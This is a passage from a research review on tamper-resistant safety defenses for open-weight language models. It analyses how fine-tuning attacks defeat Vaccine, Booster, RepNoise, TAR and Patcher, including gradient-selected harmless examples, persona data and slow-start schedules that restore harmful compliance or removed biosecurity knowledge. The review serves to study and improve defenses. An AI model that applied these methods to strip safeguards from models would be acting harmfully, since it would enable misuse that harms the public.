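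These results don't show that immunized open weights would resist unfamiliar data. Buffer-and-Reinforce requires the provider to control the training, and the main comparison leaves out alignment-stage defenses such as Vaccine and RepNoise. LAT and BeaverTails also both consist of harmful questions with compliant answers, so switching between them is a much smaller change than switching from questions to toxic text. Security Vectors was stable across harmful shares here but weakened steadily at higher learning rates in Rosati and colleagues' tests, so a stable score across harmful shares doesn't guarantee resistance to other changes.

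Li and colleagues found a related limit when they tested attacks and defenses applied before, during and after fine-tuning. Defenses designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another, and their success depended on the model and whether it already had safety training.

### What the defender must know about the attacker's data

Each published gain depends on assumptions about the attacker's data. The table lists them for the settings tested, with the learning rates and training lengths from the original papers.

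| Defense | What the defender must know or control |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | The data is mostly harmless. The gain over ordinary alignment was about 10 points at a 5% harmful share and 3 points at 20%. |
| T-Vaccine | The harmful share is low. At 20%, the defended model was as harmful as an ordinary one at 10%. |
| Booster | The dataset is small and the harmful part resembles the defender's. At 2,000 examples, the defended model was as harmful as an ordinary one at 1,000. |
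| RepNoise | The source of the harmful data. The defender also needs several thousand paired examples from it, though not the attacker's exact examples or categories. |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Neither the harmful share nor the exact source, but the provider must run the training. |

A fine-tuning service can meet some of these conditions. It can count a customer's examples exactly and cap the number. It can also screen the data to keep the harmful share low, but it can't know in advance where the remaining harmful examples will come from. A developer who releases the weights can't control the number of examples, the harmful share, or where the harmful examples come from.

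RepNoise looks the most dependent on the source of the data, but it is also the only one of the four alignment-stage defenses in the table for which this report has a published test on harmful data from a different source. The sweeps for Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster all used BeaverTails for both defense and attack, so their gains may depend just as much on a matching source.

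## Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless

All the attacks so far trained the model on openly harmful material. A defense may also face training data with no harmful content, either because an honest customer is fine-tuning the model for a task or because an attacker wants to get past a provider's content filter. This data can take several forms:

- Ordinary task data: film reviews, mathematics problems or general instructions that someone collected for another purpose. Any loss of safety is an accident.
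- Selected examples: harmless examples that someone picked out of an ordinary dataset because training on them weakens refusals.
- Persona data: harmless requests and answers that teach the model to act as an agent that obeys every instruction.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Many behaviors depend on the same weights, so a training step that improves one can weaken another. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a harmless example $z$. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the gradient on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on the same requests paired with refusals. A small step of size $\eta$ on the harmless example changes the harmful-answer loss by about $-\eta\, g_z \cdot g_{\text{harm}}$ and the refusal loss by about $-\eta\, g_z \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$. The refusal loss therefore rises, relative to the harmful-answer loss, by

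$$\eta\,(g_z \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g_z \cdot g_{\text{ref}}).$$

If this is positive, training on the harmless example makes a harmful answer more likely compared with a refusal.

Luxi He and colleagues used the quantity in brackets to find harmless examples that damage safety. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), training on 100 of these examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, perhaps because harmful instructions often come as numbered steps too.

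Reddy and colleagues used the same idea to filter Tulu 3, an instruction dataset of about 940,000 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Training Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest, rather than on the whole dataset, cut the success rate of GCG, an automated search for jailbreak text, by up to 22%. Filtering by a language model's judgment of each example's content worked less well. Some ordinary examples therefore seem to do more damage than others, and a content filter can miss them.

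However, the choice of examples may matter less than this suggests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on sets of 100 harmless examples, chosen at random, for high conflict with safety, or for low conflict with safety. All the sets did comparable damage. Models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning.

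Guo and colleagues think alignment mainly affects routing, their term for how the last layers turn a recognized harmful request into a refusal. They decoded each layer's activations into words and found that after harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. When they copied activations between the models from before and after fine-tuning, the final layer had the most influence on which signal was stronger. A few safety examples could restore refusals, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without any training. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models could still recognize harmful requests.

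Their geometric evidence is harder to interpret. For each part of the model, they computed

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to request $i$. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ measures how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. After 100 harmless examples, it rose by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions rose by only 1.2. Guo and colleagues treat this rise as part of the reason that refusals fail, but it could also be a result. The gradients are close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and they usually grow as it becomes less certain. That wouldn't explain why the sensitivity fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change may still be informative.

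It isn't clear why random examples did little damage in one set of experiments and a lot in the other. Guo and colleagues aligned some of their models themselves, and those models' refusals may have been easier to break than those of a commercial developer's models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the proposed explanations into those about the model and those about the data, and both kinds could be right. Fragile refusals might fail after almost any training, but sooner with some examples than with others. If so, filtering the data would let a provider reduce the damage but not prevent it.

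### The disagreement over RepNoise

The published conclusions about RepNoise and harmless data seem to contradict each other, but they come from experiments that differed in almost every respect. Rosati and colleagues write that RepNoise defends against both ordinary and persona data. Qi and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples were enough to largely restore a RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions.

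| | Rosati and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defended model | A version with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 4$ | The released version, with $\beta = 0.001$ |
| Persona data | 10 examples, 10 epochs | 100 examples, 25 epochs |
| Data from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset | All 52,002 examples | 100 selected examples, 25 epochs |
| Measure of harm | Average GPT-4 rating from 1 to 5 | The RepNoise classifier, plus the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench |

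Rosati and colleagues report these average ratings before and after fine-tuning, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Data | Undefended | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
| Alpaca | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

With persona data, RepNoise reduced the rise in harmfulness by about a quarter, from 3.18 points to 2.37, but a model rated 3.4 has still lost much of its safety. With Alpaca, the RepNoise model's rating rose by 0.97 points and the undefended model's by 0.66, so the defended model ended up more harmful. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it was slightly more susceptible, but argue that a rating of 2.13 is still far from a large increase in harmfulness. That may be true, but the defense did not help. Because RepNoise varies so much with its random seed, we can't tell from one defended model whether the defense generally makes Alpaca training more dangerous.

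We can't convert these averages into the HEx-PHI results, which count only answers with the top rating of 5. If $m$ is the average rating, the share of top-rated answers is at most $(m-1)/4$. For an average of 3.4, the maximum is 60%, but the share could be zero if GPT-4 gave most answers a 3 or 4.

For persona data, the two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a few harmless examples made the defended model much more harmful. Qi and colleagues found that the defense failed more completely, but they used ten times as many examples and more epochs. For Alpaca, the results hardly conflict, because one paper tested the whole dataset and the other tested examples chosen for their effect on safety. The results do conflict with the claim that RepNoise defends against both kinds of data, which Rosati and colleagues' own numbers don't support.

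The defended models differ, and either could be more resistant to harmless fine-tuning. In the earlier tests of RepNoise's settings, a model with $\beta = 4$ resisted the strongest main attack far less well than one with $\beta = 0.001$, which suggests that Qi and colleagues tested the stronger version. But when Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect harmfulness from the models' activations, setting $\beta$ to 4 lowered the classifiers' accuracy more, so the $\beta = 4$ version may retain less information about harmfulness for harmless training to recover. Testing both versions on the same data with the same judge would settle this.

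The successful attacks were also small. Training on 100 examples for 25 epochs in batches of 64 takes only about 50 steps. Qi and colleagues estimate that the persona attack needed less than half the computation of the 10,000-example harmful attack that RepNoise was reported to withstand. Its learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ was lower than any in the main RepNoise tests, and the rate for the selected Alpaca examples, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, was within the range of those tests. Qi and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and asked the test questions in the same prompt format as the training data, which an attacker could also do.

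### Harmless training followed by a harmful attack

Harmless training may make a later harmful attack easier even if it leaves a model's refusals intact. Rosati and colleagues tested this on the five structured-data tasks they had used to check that RepNoise models could still learn. They fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on each task for one epoch at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. They then ran the weakest of their main attacks, which used 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, before and after that attack.

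| Harmless task | Training examples | Undefended | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| Video games (ViGGO) | 5,100 | 0.03 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Restaurants (E2E NLG) | 33,500 | 0.05 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.01 |
| Mixed topics (DART) | 62,700 | 0.05 → 0.69 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Dutch and English news (CACAPO) | 15,000 | 0.06 → 0.67 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Weather reports | 25,400 | 0.05 → 0.55 | 0.01 → 0.08 |

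The harmless tasks barely changed the undefended model's harmfulness, but the attack that followed was more effective in all five cases. A provider that checks a model only after a customer's harmless fine-tuning could therefore miss that the model has become easier to attack.

RepNoise held up much better. Its score after the attack rose above 0.08 only when the model had first trained on the news data, where it reached 0.27. Rosati and colleagues take this as a sign that harmless fine-tuning could undo the defense. The amount of harmless data doesn't explain the exception, because the attack had no effect after training on DART, which had four times as many examples. The cause might be something about the news data, or chance. The scores of zero also need some caution, since broken output had produced zeros in other RepNoise tests.

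Because the harmful attack was the weakest of the six, this experiment can't show whether RepNoise would survive harmless training followed by a stronger attack. TAR had a similar weakness until its designers added attacks of this kind to the simulations.

### Restoring TAR's biosecurity knowledge

Qi and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on harmless text alone could undo TAR. They used TAR's retain set, which was meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities while TAR removed its hazardous biology knowledge. They kept the slow-start learning-rate schedule that had worked with hazardous text. After 1,000 steps, the second TAR checkpoint largely recovered its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, both with TAR's training code and with the researchers' own.

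An attacker might therefore be able to defeat TAR's main safeguard without any hazardous text. Qi and colleagues argue that the model probably still had the supposedly removed knowledge, because data that doesn't contain that knowledge shouldn't be able to restore it.

TAR's designers removed biology texts from the retain data before training the second checkpoint. If the retain set used in the attack still contained some of these texts, the model could have relearned related biology from them. Repeating the attack with text unrelated to biology would help rule this out. Training on harmless data might also have repaired some of the general damage TAR caused, making the model better at answering questions of any kind.

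### Vaccine, Booster and later defenses

There is less evidence about Vaccine and Booster, and most of it comes from ordinary task data. Their designers varied the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, and some runs used film reviews with no harmful examples. After these runs, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 6.2 percentage points less often than the ordinarily aligned model. The Booster and T-Vaccine models were within one point of the ordinarily aligned models they were compared with.

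Vaccine's advantage may have existed before fine-tuning. The Booster and T-Vaccine results provide little evidence about resistance, because the film reviews did almost no damage to the ordinarily aligned models either. A harder test would use data that makes an undefended model much less safe.

Booster might give some protection against harmless data, because it makes the gradient of the harmful loss smaller. A training step on harmless data can lower the harmful loss by at most about $\eta\,\|g_z\|\,\|g_{\text{harm}}\|$, so a smaller harmful gradient lowers this limit. But this argument only covers small steps near the released weights, and it leaves out the refusal loss, which training on harmless data could raise.

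For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless data, using 1,350 passages from a collection of books called BookCorpus. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and searched for the most harmful settings, as they did with the malicious attacks. An honest customer wouldn't do this search, so the results probably overstate the usual risk of causing harm by accident.

The tests covered seven alignment-stage defenses, including Booster, T-Vaccine and TAR. Hossain and colleagues concluded that none of them robustly resisted the full set of attacks, which used both harmless and malicious data, while preserving the model's ability. They also tested models released by other researchers, and one of these, defended with CRL, did better on harmless data. CRL trains a model to represent harmful prompts similarly, which makes it harder for the model to answer any one of them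 in detail. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After malicious attacks, both scored 0.85.

CRL may therefore reduce accidental damage without stopping an attacker. Qi and colleagues consider that worthwhile progress, as long as developers claim no more than this.

RSN-Tune was designed specifically to keep harmless fine-tuning from making models less safe. It identifies neurons that respond to harmful requests, excludes those that matter for general tasks, and trains the rest to produce refusals. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their own implementation reduced harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning, and they found no benefit when they ran the original code.

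Defenses that control the fine-tuning itself have mixed results. In the Buffer-and-Reinforce tests that used no harmful data, Security Vectors reduced the share of harmful answers by only about a quarter. This is probably because its frozen LoRA is meant to weaken the training signal from harmful examples, and there were none. Buffer-and-Reinforce and mixing safety examples into the customer's data each reduced the share by about three-quarters.

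Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and ASAM, which trains toward weights where the loss is flat. Both reduced the damage from small harmless datasets but became less effective as the datasets grew. A defense that passes a test with 100 harmless examples could still fail with a customer's full dataset.

Published results for Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster on selected examples or persona data are hard to find. Li and colleagues note that experiments on alignment-stage defenses mostly use harmful data from the same source as the defender's, and that nobody has systematically tested these defenses on data from other sources. The film-review results are not a substitute for such tests, because datasets that look harmless can differ widely in their effects. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, 10 persona examples raised the undefended model's harmfulness rating almost five times as much as all 52,002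 Alpaca examples did.

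## What the failures show about how the defenses work

The Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise papers each explain why their method should work. These explanations lead to different predictions about which attacks should succeed, so the stronger attacks also test the explanations.

### Protection close to the released weights

Booster limits the effect of harmful training only over a short distance. Suppose an attack moves the weights a distance $d$ along some path. Let $s(r)$ be how steeply the harmful loss is falling once the weights have moved a distance $r$. The total fall in the loss is

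$$\int_0^d s(r)\,dr.$$

Booster's penalty applies to one simulated step of length $\alpha$, so it covers at most the part of this integral between 0 and $\alpha$ and does not limit the slope beyond that. Similarly, Vaccine trains the model to refuse when its embeddings shift by up to $\rho$, but does not train it for larger shifts.

Zloczower and colleagues extend this reasoning to all fifteen defenses in their survey, arguing that enough training moves the weights outside the region, or past the simulated attack, that the defender prepared for. The defender can't fix this just by preparing for a longer attack, because the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the released weights. This locality explanation fits the main result of their continued-training experiment, that most of the defenses failed.

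It is much less useful for predicting when a defense will fail. An early AdamW step has a length of about $\eta\sqrt{N}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of weights being trained. At Booster's usual fine-tuning learning rate of $10^{-5}$, that is about 0.8 for all seven billion weights of Llama-2-7B, or about 0.045 for a LoRA with 20 million trainable weights. Booster's simulated step has a length of 0.1, though the comparison is rough because Booster takes that step in the weights of its own LoRA. A real attack could therefore pass the simulated distance within a few steps, yet the Booster model still refused most harmful requests after 2,000 steps.

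When Huang and colleagues cut $\alpha$, the length of Booster's simulated step, from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of harmful answers after the default attack fell from 8.3% to 4.7%. This is another result we wouldn't expect from locality, because if protection reached only as far as the simulated step, the shorter step should have protected less. Booster's training seems to flatten the harmful loss over a much longer distance than the one it penalizes, but we can't tell from the objective how long that distance is.

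Vaccine raises a similar problem. Rosati and colleagues used it to train one model with $\rho = 1$ and another with $\rho = 10$, and the two models' scores differed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 after each of six attacks. Fine-tuning should have taken longer to move the embeddings out of a region ten times larger. Perhaps Vaccine's linear approximation of the worst shift is too inaccurate at $\rho = 10$. Or fine-tuning may shift the embeddings in directions that Vaccine doesn't train against. Vaccine computes a new shift for each batch to make refusals less likely. An attacker instead keeps adjusting the same weights, which affect every prompt, to make harmful answers more likely. A direct test would measure how far the embeddings have moved when refusals start to fail and compare that distance with $\rho$.

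### A toy example of a flat stretch

A defense that only flattens the loss near the released weights can make a model look immune. In an invented example with a single weight, the defended model's harmful loss falls with a slope of 0.01 until the weight has moved a distance of 1, and with a slope of 1 after that. The undefended model's slope is 1 from the start.

With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, each step on the flat part covers $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, so crossing it takes 1,000 steps. A 500-step test ends halfway across, with the loss only 0.005 lower than at the start, so the tester may well conclude that the model is immune. The ten steps after the crossing lower the loss by 1, which is 100 times as much as the first 1,000 steps did.

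With a learning rate ten times higher, crossing the flat part takes 100 steps. An idealized optimizer that, like Adam, divides each gradient by its recent size moves the weight 0.1 per step however gentle the slope is, so it crosses in 10 steps.

| Optimizer | Steps to cross the flat part | Steps to lower the loss by 1, undefended | Steps to lower the loss by 1, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, rate 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | About 1,010 |
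| Gradient descent, rate 1 | 100 | 1 | About 101 |
| Idealized Adam, 0.1 per step | 10 | 10 | About 20 |

The higher learning rate shortens the attack but leaves the ratio between the two models at about 100. Rescaling the gradient cuts the ratio to 2. A defense that works by shrinking the harmful gradient could therefore lose most of its effect against an optimizer whose step size doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

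The example also shows how a standard check can miss a failure. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that evaluators should double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack doesn't become more successful. Here, a tester who went from 500 steps of slow gradient descent to 1,000 would miss the failure, and would have to double again, to 2,000, to see it.

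The idealization leaves out two features of real training. One is the small constant $\varepsilon$ that Adam adds to the denominator of its update, which shortens steps when gradients are extremely small. If a gradient over seven billion weights has a total length of 0.01, the typical gradient for one weight is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, a common value, the steps would be only 8% shorter. Gradients in the flat part would have to be about ten times smaller for $\varepsilon$ to shorten the steps by almost half.

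The other missing feature is noise, and it can matter much more. Suppose the data also includes harmless examples, whose gradients on the same weight have a typical size of 1 but average to zero, while the harmful examples add a steady 0.01. The optimizer now divides the gradient by about 1, so the weight drifts only $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ per step. At that rate it needs about 1,000 steps to get across, the same as with plain gradient descent, although random movement could carry it across sooner.

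This may help explain why Booster did better in its original tests than in later ones. Huang and colleagues attacked it with AdamW, yet the harmful loss fell slowly for 2,000 steps, which would not happen with the idealized optimizer. But 90% of their data was film reviews, whose gradients could have kept the optimizer from scaling up the weak harmful signal. Zloczower and colleagues also used AdamW, but only on harmful data. In most of their runs, harmfulness rose over the same range of training as in the undefended model, which is roughly consistent with the last row of the table.

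Zloczower and colleagues' result would look the same if the defended models had never had a flat stretch in the loss. They describe flatness as only one possible mechanism, and their curves show harmfulness and ability, not the slope of the loss. The TAR attacks that replaced AdamW with SGD are also poor evidence about flatness, because they kept AdamW's learning rates and may have been too weak. A better experiment would run plain gradient descent and AdamW on the same defended and undefended models, with learning rates at which both optimizers make the undefended model harmful after the same number of steps. If flatness protects the defended model, that model should take many more steps to become harmful under plain gradient descent than under AdamW.

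### Whether RepNoise removes information

Rosati and colleagues make a stronger claim, that RepNoise removes information about harmful text at every layer. In their best test of this claim, they froze some of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers while training the defense, then attacked the resulting model. The table gives harmfulness scores after three attacks.

| Layers frozen while training the defense | $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples |
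|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defense | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

RepNoise gave no protection unless it could change the early layers, and against two of the three attacks it also needed to change the middle layers. Freezing the last layer alone broke the defense against the middle of the three attacks, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last one, did not. RepNoise's sensitivity to small changes in its training could explain this inconsistency, so single scores in the table may be unreliable. The failure with frozen early layers is more convincing because it appears in all three attacks.

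The experiment shows where RepNoise has to change the model, but not what the changes do. The result fits the claim that RepNoise removes information about harmful text, because an attacker could retrain the later layers to use any such information left in the early layers. But RepNoise might instead change the early layers in a way that disrupts the attacker's training without removing information.

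Rosati and colleagues also fed each layer's activations directly into the model's output stage and measured the probability of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. RepNoise made the harmful texts less probable at nearly every layer. A simpler defense, with only the stability and gradient-ascent terms, did so mainly near the last layer. RepNoise's ascent term uses the same measurement, so the result mostly confirms that training optimized the loss as intended. After a successful attack, harmful texts became about as probable as in an attacked model with no defense.

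More surprisingly, the noise term didn't protect the model on its own, although by the paper's theory it should make harmful weights harder to reach. With the ascent term removed from the loss, the defended model scored 0.77 after the weakest attack (1,000 examples at $3 \times 10^{-5}$), which was worse than the undefended model, and 0.74 after the strongest (10,000 at $8 \times 10^{-5}$). With the noise term removed instead, it scored 0.08 and 0.71. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may leave simpler representations that are easier to learn from, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

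RepNoise's theory also conflicts with Booster's. In the RepNoise paper's simplified model of training, large gradients of the harmful loss make harmful weights harder to reach, while Booster tries to make those gradients small. Booster's reasoning is sounder for small steps, because each step lowers the loss by about $\eta \|\nabla h\|^2$, so larger gradients speed up the attack. But large gradients can stop an attacker when the steps overshoot, as seems to happen with TAR. Something similar may happen with RepNoise, whose defended model produced broken text at two learning rates where the undefended model stayed fluent.

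### What the probes measured

Rosati and colleagues ran a more direct test with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They ran 15,000 BeaverTails examples, about half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged the activations at each layer. They trained a probe on 80% of the examples to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random seeds. If RepNoise had removed information about harmfulness, the probes should have become less accurate.

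The answer depended on $\beta$, a weight in RepNoise's loss. The main text reports probes of an earlier version of the defense, while an appendix covers the version used for the main results.

| Version of RepNoise | Probe accuracy compared with the original model | Harmfulness score after the strongest main attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 4$ (earlier version) | Clearly lower ($p < 5 \times 10^{-12}$) | 0.65 |
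| $\beta = 0.001$ (main results) | Lower by 0.003 ($p = 0.065$) | 0.12 |

A drop of 0.003 is 0.3 percentage points. If the defense had no effect on the probes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The version that resisted the attack well had lost almost no information, while the one that clearly lost information resisted poorly. This comparison doesn't support the idea that RepNoise works by removing this information, though two versions are too few to conclude that losing it makes a model less resistant.

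The probes test whether a model's activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so their accuracy doesn't show that RepNoise left harmful knowledge intact. A model can recognize a harmful answer without being able to write one, and it needs some information about what is harmful to refuse. Even if RepNoise fully succeeded, turning the activations on harmful text into noise and leaving the others alone, a probe could separate the two groups by that difference.

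Rosati and colleagues' tests on the undefended model show the same limitation. Harmful fine-tuning made the model comply with harmful requests but did not improve the probes' accuracy. The researchers plausibly conclude that the attack uses information the model already has, but the result also means that probe accuracy doesn't track how harmful a model's answers are. A more relevant probe would test whether a harmful answer's topic, or the method it describes, can still be predicted from the model's activations.

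RepNoise's weak protection of the base version of Llama-2-7B is also hard to explain if the defense removes what a model needs to write harmful answers. After 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest of the main learning rates, the defended base model scored 0.63, compared with 0.12 for the defended chat version. Removal shouldn't depend so much on whether the model had already learned to refuse. RepNoise may instead work partly by strengthening existing refusals, although the settings for the chat version may also have suited the base version badly.

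### The argument from harmless data

Qi and colleagues give a different argument against removal, based on their attacks with harmless data. If a model has lost the information it needs for a task, training on data that contains none of that information shouldn't restore its ability to do the task. Such training largely undid both RepNoise and TAR, so perhaps neither defense removed the information.

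The main objection is that harmless training could have repaired the model's general ability to answer questions without bringing back any removed content. For a multiple-choice test, a little algebra shows how far this goes. Suppose a damaged model gives a usable answer to a share $u$ of the questions and is right on a share $c$ of those. On the rest it does no better than guessing among four options. Its expected score is

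$$uc + \frac{1-u}{4}.$$

If the knowledge is gone, $c$ is $1/4$, so repairing the model's ability to answer raises $u$ but leaves the score at 25%, the same as guessing. If the model still has the knowledge, with $c = 0.7$ for example, raising $u$ from 0 to 0.8 lifts the score from 25% to 61%. General repair therefore helps on this test only if the model still has relevant knowledge, so the objection doesn't explain TAR's recovery.

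The recovery could still come from related biology in the harmless data or from better general reasoning, which helps a model rule out wrong options. To test both explanations, researchers could take a model that never learned the biosecurity material, train it on the same harmless data, and see whether its score also rises. If it doesn't, the case that the TAR model retained the knowledge becomes much stronger.

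The objection is stronger for RepNoise, because the tests of whether harmful behavior returns mainly measure compliance with harmful requests, many of which need little specialized knowledge. Once harmless training has made a model willing to answer everything, it might use everyday knowledge to write new harmful answers, even if it has lost the kind found in BeaverTails. The removed content would then still be missing in a narrow sense. But RepNoise was supposed to make harmful behavior hard to recover, and recovering it takes only about 50 training steps on harmless examples.

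The kind of harmless data seems to matter more than the amount. Training on 62,700 structured-data examples didn't make the RepNoise model harmful, but training on 100 selected instructions or persona examples did. The smaller sets taught the model to answer people, which fits the idea that it had kept the ability to produce harmful answers and only needed to start complying with requests. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that has learned to write structured data may answer every question that way, and a classifier may then rate it as safe.

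*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that some safeguards tested mainly against fine-tuning also failed under weight edits that involve no training.

### Comparing the explanations

The results suggest four explanations for why these defenses fail:

- Local protection: the defense covers only a region around the released weights.
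- Unstable optimization: the defense works by disrupting the attacker's training, so it fails when the training is stable.
- Retained information: the model never lost what it needs to give harmful answers.
- Narrow defense data: the defense covers only data like the defender's own.

The table shows how well each explanation accounts for the main failures.

| Failure | Local protection | Unstable optimization | Retained information | Narrow defense data |
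|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps or a higher learning rate on the same harmful data | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Reordered data (RepNoise) | Partly | Possibly | Partly | No |
| A slower start (TAR) | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Harmful data from a new source (RepNoise) | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Harmless data (RepNoise and TAR) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| A different seed for the defender's training (RepNoise) | No | No | No | No |

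The best explanation for the failures under longer training is that the defenses protect a model only near its starting weights. But a slower start also defeated TAR, and a short, gentle attack with questions from another dataset defeated RepNoise. Both attacks looked weaker, so the direction in which training moves the weights must matter as well as the distance.

The unstable optimization explanation has passed the most demanding test, because Qi and colleagues used it to predict which change would break TAR. They suggest it only for TAR, and it doesn't explain why higher learning rates broke RepNoise and Vaccine, since larger steps should make training even less stable.

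Retained information explains why recovery takes so little training and why harmless data can be enough. On its own, it can't explain why one attack succeeds and another fails, because the information would be there in both cases. It works best combined with the other explanations. The model keeps the ability to give harmful answers, and the defense adds an obstacle that some kinds of training avoid.

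One explanation for the failures is that the defenses were trained on too narrow a range of data. The main evidence is that RepNoise resisted fine-tuning on questions from a new source once its own training included some of them. But this explanation can't account for the attacks that used the defender's own examples in a new order. We could extend it to TAR by counting training schedules as a kind of data that the defender's simulations left out. The explanation would then be only that defenses fail against attacks their training didn't cover, which is hard to test.

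If several of these explanations are right, fixing one weakness will leave the others. More varied data might protect RepNoise against harmful questions from new sources but not against a second epoch of training. Simulating attacks with a slow start might make TAR more robust to that schedule but leave the hazardous knowledge in the model.

None of the four explains why RepNoise depends so much on the defender's random seed. Rosati and colleagues trained three models with different seeds but the same data, objective and settings, so the difference must come from the weights each run reached. Comparing the harmful loss around those weights, and how it changes during the same attack, could show how the most resistant model differs from the other two.

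## Whether newer defenses withstand stronger attacks

If a defense fails because its simulated attack was too weak, its builders can simulate a stronger one or combine several kinds of protection. Four defenses published in 2026 use these approaches. Patcher lengthens the simulated attack, AntiDote trains a second network to generate attacks, Antibody adds protection during fine-tuning, and VaccineBooster merges Vaccine with Booster.

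### Patcher's longer simulated attack

TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update to the defended model, so lengthening the attack makes every update more expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces Patcher, which avoids this by running one long attack and reusing its result many times. The procedure is:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune all the copy's weights on harmful answers for 300 steps.
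2. Subtract the original weights $\theta$ from the attacked weights. The difference, $\delta$, is the attack vector.
3. For 1,000 steps, keep $\delta$ fixed and train the original model to give safe answers both with and without $\delta$ added to its weights.
4. Repeat the whole cycle 15 times.

The loss in the third step is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

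where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The defender runs 4,500 attack steps in total. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive updates would take 4.5 million.

A bound on the defender's error explains why a longer simulation should help. Suppose the real attack lasts $n$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ and the simulated one lasts $m$ steps, with $m$ no larger than $n$. The defender needs the gradient of the safe-answer loss after the real attack but can only estimate it. Patcher's designers show that, when the learning rate is small, the relative error $\sigma$ of the estimate is at most about

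$$\eta M_- n + \eta M_+ G\,(n - m).$$

Here $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the second term but not the first, which grows with the number of steps the attacker takes. The defender's update is guaranteed to help only if $\sigma$ is below 1, so the bound gives no guarantee against a long enough attack. It also assumes that the simulated and real attacks use plain gradient descent with the same harmful data and learning rate.

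Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 greatly improved the defense, but further increases brought smaller gains. Patcher's designers suggest that this is because real and simulated attacks use different data and so diverge as they get longer. Reusing each $\delta$ for more updates also weakened the defense. After the default attack, the model complied with 11.0% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when each vector was used for 500 updates, and with 18.2% when it was used for 1,000. The main results use 1,000, so recomputing $\delta$ more often might improve them, though it would take more compute.

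A parallel version runs the attack and the defense on separate processors. Every 1,000 steps, the defending process publishes a copy of its weights and checks for a newly attacked model. The attacking process takes the latest copy and fine-tunes it on harmful answers. The defending process then subtracts its own current weights from the attacked model's to get $\delta$, so the vector is slightly out of date. Running in parallel made little difference on AdvBench (19.0% compared with 18.2%) but more on BeaverTails prompts (26.1% compared with 18.1%).

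### How Patcher holds up

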